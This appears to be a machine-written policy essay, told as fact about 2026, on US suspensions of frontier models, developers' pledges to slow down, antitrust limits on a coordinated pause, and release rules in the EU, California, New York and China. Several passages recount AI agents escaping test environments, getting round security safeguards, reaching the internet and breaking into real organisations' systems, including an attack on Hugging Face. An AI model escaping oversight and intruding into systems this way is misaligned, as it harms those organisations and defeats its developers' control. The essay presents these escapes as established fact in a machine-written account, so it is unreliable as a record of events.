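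Conner calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps work like a licensing system, even though no law creates one. The government sets the standards a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access and tells the company when it may release the model to the public. He cites Fable 5 as evidence that taking part is voluntary "in name only", since the government punished a company that refused its request.

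The White House officially denies approving releases. The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Trump has not withdrawn that text. Just Security adds that he could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without some authority from Congress. But when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes his post announcing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model.

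The denial and the accusation can both be accurate. A developer can legally release a model without asking anyone, but after June doing so would be a serious risk. For developers, this is in some ways worse than formal licensing, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal a refusal.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or blocking one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He has no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders would not know if it had. He is unwilling to assume the administration is acting in good faith after its earlier fight with Anthropic.

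Conner would let the government keep this power, but he wants disclosure and a right to go to court. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that another administration might also have acted against Fable 5. His case rests mainly on two episodes in one month, both before the framework existed, so it is weaker as a description of how the government has used the framework since.

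### Fast, narrow and short

The government needed less than five hours to remove a model that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. Acting quickly is therefore not the hard part of a deployment moratorium, at least when an American company runs the model on servers it controls.

These interventions lacked several things a moratorium would need. Officials named particular models and did not publish a capability threshold, so nobody could tell in advance whether the next model would be allowed. They acted on fears about hacking and did not require either developer to show that its model would stay under human control, which is what most advocates of a moratorium care about. Both holds also ended through private talks. Anthropic published what it had changed to get Fable 5 back, but OpenAI had to satisfy a test that no outsider had seen.

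Each hold lasted less than three weeks, long enough to repair a classifier, but advocates of a moratorium want time for research that takes months or years. Rozenshtein noted that the government had a reason to settle quickly, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The pressure to settle would be much stronger under a general moratorium.

### Whether uneven treatment helps rivals

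A government that stops one developer but not its competitors puts that developer in the worst position in the earlier two-developer example, holding back while others sell. Anthropic was in this position at first. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company, which did little to ease suspicions that the government was acting on a grudge.

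The suspension did less commercial damage than the example would suggest. It fell entirely within the second quarter, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in both the second and third quarters. The interruption evidently did not drive away large numbers of customers, though sales might have grown faster without it.

Anthropic was also lucky in its timing. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic could fall back on Opus 4.8, which was still ahead of its competitors' models. OpenAI could not sell a better model to everyone in the meantime, because the government had asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and Fable 5 had stayed offline for another three months, many businesses would probably have switched to OpenAI.

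The request to OpenAI weakens the charge that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, though OpenAI was treated more gently. OpenAI could serve selected customers from the first day, while Anthropic could not serve any for two weeks. The companies' conduct explains part of the difference, since Anthropic had refused to withdraw its model and OpenAI agreed to wait. Fable 5 was also already in public use, so officials could not limit the damage by delaying its launch.

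Frazier and Rozenshtein also warned that officials who help choose trusted partners could give some companies an advantage over others, because a company left off the list has weaker tools for finding flaws in its own software.

Foreign competitors have more to gain from the restrictions than American ones, but a delay of 12 or 18 days does little to help them catch up. GLM-5.2 was still months behind the leading closed models in hacking. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, overstated the effect of a few weeks' delay when it argued that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and hand the market to Chinese developers.

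The effect on trust could last longer. Lutnick directed his order at foreigners, and businesses outside the United States learned that they could lose an American model in one evening without being told why. A bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Seoul now has a reason to keep a second supplier, or to run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can switch it off. Each further suspension, even one of a few days, would strengthen that reason.

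Treating American developers alike would remove much of the problem between them. Days before the June order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic again asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. But even a rule that treated all American developers equally would have left Kimi K2.7 on the market.

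## The developers' joint call to slow down, and antitrust law

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in an essay on recursive self-improvement that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that a market leader was offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did too.

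The offer depended on several well-funded developers in more than one country stopping on the same terms, and each would need a way to check the others. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. None of this was in place in June, so the offer did not require Anthropic to give anything up at the time.

By the end of November, the heads of four leading developers had endorsed slower development, six companies had signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic had paused some releases on its own. But the developers had announced no agreement to hold back models together, and American antitrust law is one of the obstacles to such an agreement.

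### From the employees' statement to the September endorsements

In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not specify when those tools should be used. They argued that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

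The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate, meaning that each developer would know the others saw the need too. He also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

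On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay on pacing. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Amodei promised that Anthropic would do so regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some useful forms of this coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

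Amodei wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic had its own reasons to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and got into real organisations' live systems.

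Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI developer, endorsed the essay within an hour, saying "Dario is right". Sam Altman followed 90 minutes later. Demis Hassabis endorsed it that evening, calling the direction correct but saying the details needed work. None of the three said how fast development should go, and Berkowitz wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks dared the companies to start slowing down without waiting for the government, so their conduct since then is a fair test of whether they meant it.

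### What embedded evaluators add

An embedded evaluator would have an office, an access badge and a company laptop, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei wants evaluators from independent groups such as METR to check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators.

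Evaluators matter to any joint slowdown because they can check whether developers are keeping their promises. Outsiders can't see a training run or the internal use of an unreleased model, and a developer that suspects its rivals of cheating may cheat first.

Evaluators should tell rivals only whether a developer is keeping its promise, because teams in the Oxford race model usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities.

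### The White House Accord

The Trump administration at first resisted the call to slow down, but on 29 September the president and six AI companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

The accord has four layers: controls on frontier models, monitoring inside the company, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the parties called it "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation. A company that breaks it therefore faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. That embarrassment is unlikely to cost the company anywhere near $15bn, the amount a penalty had to exceed in the earlier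 two-developer example.

The accord also covers how companies supervise their work but lets them decide how fast to proceed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms differ considerably from what four chief executives had endorsed 17 days earlier. The accord's most useful part for a later slowdown is the independent audit, since an auditor who already works with all six companies could also check whether they kept a promise to wait.

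### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the five principles:

1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
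3. Embedded evaluators work inside each developer.
4. A developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period was new. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, though people wrongly treat it as something that either happens or doesn't, and he uses the wait to draw a line between the extremes. At one extreme, developers have for years used models to write code that filters training data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, without any human understanding the process. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company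 should let it.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The last two would apply even if every country agreed to stop, so his objection to a general pause does not rest only on the fear of losing a race.

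He doesn't object to blocking particular models. Under his testing rule and thresholds, the authorities could keep a stronger model off the market until its developer met a safety standard. A law based on the rule and thresholds would be a deployment moratorium for any model that failed, and it would also cover training.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

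### How much time a waiting period buys

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

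The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the experiment is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. If all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would delay that model by 84 days. He rightly calls this assumption optimistic, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

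Suppose research with the older model runs at a fraction *r* of the speed it would reach with the new one. A wait of *W* days then costs the developer only

*W* × (1 − *r*)

days of progress. The table gives the total delay over six generations, assuming that each takes longer to develop than the wait lasts.

| Research speed with the older model | Delay from 14-day waits | Delay from 90-day waits |
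|---|---|---|
| Zero, as Häggström assumes | 84 days | 540 days |
| Half the speed with the new model | 42 days | 270 days |
| 80% of the speed with the new model | 17 days | 108 days |

Only the 90-day wait would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and only if all progress stopped during it. An agency that wanted a year of delay would have to use its power to lengthen the wait or combine it with other limits.

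But a waiting period slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, because each delayed model would have sped up research more. A fixed cap on computing power doesn't do this. This advantage is a reason to keep the waiting period but make it much longer than 14 days.

The time needed for testing is another reason. OpenAI took more than three weeks to reach its conclusion about Astra's hacking ability, so a 14-day wait that began with the first evidence would have ended before the company reached it.

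### Pacing compared with a moratorium

Pacing is stricter than a deployment moratorium in one respect, because Amodei's proposals also reach training and internal research.

A waiting period and a moratorium also end differently. When a waiting period runs out, the developer may proceed even if nobody has shown the model to be safe, whereas a moratorium continues until somebody has. Making the wait longer doesn't remove this difference in the burden of proof. Amodei's thresholds, like a moratorium, put the burden on the developer. They differ from a moratorium in degree, because how often they would stop a model depends on how demanding they are.

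Much of the disagreement is about whether careful work can make the danger small. Amodei writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". If he is right, they only need to slow down enough to do the work properly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems but considers Anthropic's highest standards "woefully inadequate" for future ones.

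Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h. After the second essay, he thought 85 km/h was more accurate. He wants the driver to stop. In this comparison, he assumes that the driver sees no further at a lower speed. Amodei expects that extra time, outside testers and embedded evaluators would reveal danger early enough to act. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, which gives Häggström's view some support. Slowing down helps only if the checks improve faster than they would have at full speed.

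Häggström also thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop even if nobody joins it. Supporters call this position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in a November debate, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised his argument. A company that stops by itself doesn't need an exemption from antitrust law, because it has made no agreement with anyone.

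### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement. Rivals may act alike, and even copy each other openly, as long as each decides for itself.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. The classic examples are agreements to fix prices or to restrict output, which is how much the companies produce or sell. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause has the form of an output restriction, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

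Antitrust law treats such agreements harshly because they normally hurt customers. If developers had agreed in September to release nothing new, for instance, customers would not have had the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and the companies would have saved money on competing. In the earlier payoff table, both developers do better when both hold, and the same is true of companies in an ordinary cartel. The AI case differs because restraint might prevent a disaster, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider that.

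A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and companies could not override that decision by arguing that competition was unsafe in their industry. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and would face triple damages if it lost.

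Sharing safety findings carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a new jailbreak, both can fix their safeguards and keep selling their models, so customers lose nothing. A court would therefore be more likely to weigh the benefits of such cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint testing and pooled resources among the kinds of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risks. He warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from cooperation that is clearly beneficial.

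The legal risk grows when a finding obliges a rival to act. Felstead rates the risk of each version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but it still works like a joint restraint |
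| Developers agree directly to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| A statute requires the pause | Largely disappears |

The features that would make a pause effective would also make it easier to challenge in court. Developers would trust a pause more if it included a clear commitment, a duty to notify rivals, compliance checks and consequences for cheating. A plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to challenge, but developers could abandon it more easily.

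### The subscribers' lawsuit

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, six days after the endorsements. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

The claim looks weak if the public statements are the main evidence. Musk and Altman said they agreed with an essay, which is different from agreeing with each other to withhold a product. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in the two months after the suit, which may be one of the companies' better defences.

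Still, the suit shows that companies can face an antitrust claim over public remarks. Lawyers for the four companies will be much more nervous about a signed agreement that sets dates and thresholds.

### What a waiver, guidance or a statute would change

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers discuss safety. ABC News reported that Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI can delay its own models, admit evaluators and publish its findings without anyone's permission. An exemption matters only for steps the companies cannot take alone, and both men have said that controlling the pace of frontier development as a whole depends on others.

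A waiver from the administration would remove the threat of federal prosecution for whatever it covered, but not necessarily the threat of other lawsuits. Felstead points out that state attorneys general are not bound by federal decisions about whom to prosecute, and customers can bring class actions. To protect developers from those suits as well, Congress would have to write the exemption into law.

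Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal antitrust enforcers, would do less but could come sooner. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the agencies revive and update their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into such guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work. Felstead would also like new guidelines to explain when an arrangement to pause could qualify. Guidance makes the enforcers' behaviour easier to predict, but judges may disagree with it.

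Antitrust specialists seem to prefer this modest remedy. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Their caution is understandable, since a few companies dominate AI and could use safety talks to discuss prices or keep out newcomers. But guidance alone would leave developers exposed to private suits like the one the subscribers brought. It would probably be enough for joint testing and warnings about jailbreaks, but not for a joint hold on releases.

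A statute ordering every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would solve the antitrust problem most completely, because a company that obeyed it would not be conspiring with its competitors. Developers would also not have to rely on their rivals' promises. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He wants any narrower exemption to carry conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

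### What the developers released and what they slowed

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models after their leaders endorsed pacing. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's new flagship came about two months after its previous one, so the endorsement had no visible effect on its release schedule.

A group that studied Anthropic found that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

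The two companies did slow some of their work:

| Developer | What it slowed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, from November until at least January | More time for security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days | A first step towards a legal speed limit |
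| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers against misuse need to improve |

OpenAI was reacting to a security failure, as it had been in August. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it better evidence that a developer will slow down as a precaution. He noted that six weeks is a long delay when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

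*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Their absence could slow capabilities research for longer than the six-week delay if Anthropic doesn't replace them.

The delay looks smaller compared with the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic works at twice last year's pace but makes no progress for six weeks. The other 46 weeks of the year would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at last year's pace, so Anthropic would still move 77% faster than it did last year.

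Anthropic's pause on general releases is a deployment moratorium at a single company, though its chief executive, Amodei, considers a pause in AI development infeasible. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The 14-day wait has a fixed length, but this pause lasts until Anthropic itself decides that its classifiers are good enough. Amodei describes all these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

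Anthropic had only just released Fable 5.2, and it has not begun pretraining its next model. If it has no other finished model waiting, the pause will affect it little for several months. The pause will be harder to keep when OpenAI or Google releases a better model than Fable 5.2 while Anthropic's own replacement is ready but still on hold.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their $83 offering price the week before. This fits Amodei's claim that caution can pay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have bought the shares because they thought its models were unusually powerful. A six-week delay also has little effect on the value of a company that expects to sell AI for decades.

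Altman can cite his September announcement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but this postponed a share sale rather than a model. The two developers have therefore only partly answered Sacks's challenge. Both slowed some work without waiting for the government, but by early December only Anthropic had announced a hold on its releases.

### Who could stop a developer

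Each of these steps left the decision with the company that took it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* that this is the main weakness of the debate about pace. They define control as the ability of identifiable people, who have something to lose if they fail to act, to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. By that standard, a developer can slow only itself, and independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop a system.

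Rosenbacke and colleagues understate what governments can do when they say that governments can regulate only within their borders. The US order of June took Fable 5 offline worldwide, though the shutdown had little of the accountability that the paper's definition requires.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They would accept an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested.

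Anthropic's November announcement does fairly well on the question about insiders. It includes a date in January, a number of days and a delay that actually happened. But Amodei did not name anyone who could overrule him if he decided to resume too early. On the question about outsiders, Anthropic can name its embedded evaluators, but they cannot block a release. Amodei evidently thinks somebody should have that power, since his proposed law would create it.

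To address the problem of speed, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they take to build a model and how long they take to check it. These figures would be a better basis for waiting periods than a round number of days. If checking took 40 days and the wait lasted 14, everyone could see that the wait was too short.

They suggest starting with publication, which one company can do alone, then moving to contracts that let an outsider stop the work, and finally to law. They examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule adopted by one party. The sample probably makes the strategy look more effective than it is, because people remember the small rules that grew into institutions and forget those that companies quietly dropped, such as Anthropic's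 promise to stop alone.

The contract is the more promising idea because it avoids much of the antitrust problem. A developer that gives its own evaluator the right to block a release has made no agreement with a competitor, so it needs no antitrust waiver. If its rivals independently did the same, all of them could face an outside veto without promising one another anything. The legal risk would rise if they all chose the same evaluator and let one company's failed test stop everyone. Separate vetoes would not produce a simultaneous pause, and a developer that refused to grant one could still release whatever it liked.

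## Laws and bills that would let a state block a release

A statute can bind every developer at once without raising the antitrust problem, whereas an outside veto granted by contract binds only the developer that grants it. Laws that let a state block a release differ most in what a developer may do before the authorities decide. In the European Union and the United States, it may release its model unless an official objects. In China, it must wait for approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Only the Chinese system puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a moratorium would.

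### The European Union can object after release

The EU's AI Act lets developers release a model without waiting for approval. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. They must also test the model, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice in which they promise to go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

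Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then request that the developer reduce a systemic risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it.

The first use of these powers has been slow. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October, about three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their agents' break-ins and whether any European organisations were affected. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to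 January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies. If so, opening a case will have taken at least five months, and OpenAI released two flagship models in that time.

The case may also fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents broke out during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

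Both sides can cite the text, because the duty to assess systemic risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development. The exemption also fits OpenAI's unreleased prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already launched. If the lawyers are right, European law has the same gap as a deployment moratorium, and the Commission can do little about a dangerous model until the developer sells it.

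### What the EU's maximum fine would deter

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15m if that is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50bn, it comes to

0.03 × $50bn = $1.5bn,

or about 11 days of revenue. In the earlier example of two developers with finished models, a penalty had to exceed $15bn before both would hold back. The EU's maximum is a tenth of that, and the fine would have to be 30% of turnover to reach it.

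If a developer is growing fast, the maximum fine is smaller still relative to its current revenue, because the fine is based on the previous year's revenue. If revenue has quadrupled from $12.5bn to $50bn, the maximum is $375m, less than three days of current revenue.

Restricting sales would cost a developer more. Suppose European customers account for a fifth of the $20bn that a developer in the example gains by releasing alone. If the Commission keeps the model out of Europe, the developer still gains $16bn elsewhere. Its share of the expected cost of a disaster is $5bn, so releasing the model outside Europe leaves it $11bn better off than holding the model back everywhere. It would probably do so. A single large market can protect its own customers by restricting sales, but it can't stop a release worldwide unless it accounts for a much larger share of the developer's gain.

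### California and New York require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer with more than $500m in annual revenue has to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

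State officials do not approve the report, and the law gives them no power to stop the release. The state attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50bn a year.

The duty to follow the framework is more useful than the fine suggests, because it makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding. If a developer's own framework forbids a release, going ahead breaks state law. But the developer can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to stop even if other developers did not, without breaking the law.

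New York came closer to a prohibition. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30m for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, brought the law close to California's and cut the maximum penalty to $3m. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, but that office cannot block a release either.

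In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up another state law, which calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

### China requires approval first

China has required permission before release since August 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it opens a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, decides whether the service can open. In practice, the requirement covers almost every public chatbot.

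The system has delayed products but has not stopped the industry. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services. A state can evidently make a large and competitive AI industry wait for approval.

The state's tests cover quite different risks from those that concern advocates of a moratorium. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination and infringing people's rights. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5%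 of those it should answer.

These pass marks make sense for censorship, where one bad answer does little damage, but a model that gave usable help with a biological weapon in 10% of attempts would be extremely dangerous. The standard sets no comparable test for hacking or for escape from human control. Regulators could add such tests to the existing procedure, but they would first need to know how to make them reliable, a problem Western safety institutes also face.

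The measures also apply only to services for the public in China. They exempt research and internal use, and publishing a model's weights is not clearly a service. A Chinese developer could therefore be waiting for permission to open a chatbot in Beijing while people abroad are already running the same model. The usual sanction for a public service is suspension, which removes the gain from releasing it, so the size of any fine matters much less than it does in Europe.

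### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the strictest US proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. Most of the bill concerns development, but it would also create a pre-release approval system.

The first of the bill's three main parts is a permanent ban on superintelligence. The sponsors' early summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced is narrower. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

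The second is a pause in work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

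The third part would ban any system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary in a libertarian magazine, quotes the text. The bill lists six such characteristics, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, even for internal use.

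Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use, and the sponsors' statements support that argument. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. It would be hard to argue that the hacking clause doesn't cover Astra, and almost any chatbot can deceive someone. If possession is a crime, an American who had downloaded the open weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro could also be breaking the law. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of smaller systems, but the third part goes well beyond holding back the next model.

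The condition for ending the pause could take a long time to meet. A new department would have to hire scarce specialists and then write technical rules, which usually takes a federal agency a year or more. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. The condition also requires the new department to be "fully staffed," which few agencies ever are. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write lenient rules.

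*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as holding developers to promises they had already made. Meta and OpenAI had each said they would stop developing a model that became too dangerous, and Anthropic had made its promise in 2023. The sponsors claim that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. That is unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training for two weeks, but the sponsors are right that no outsider could have forced it to pause.

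Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later his organisation joined a lawsuit seeking to freeze frontier development.

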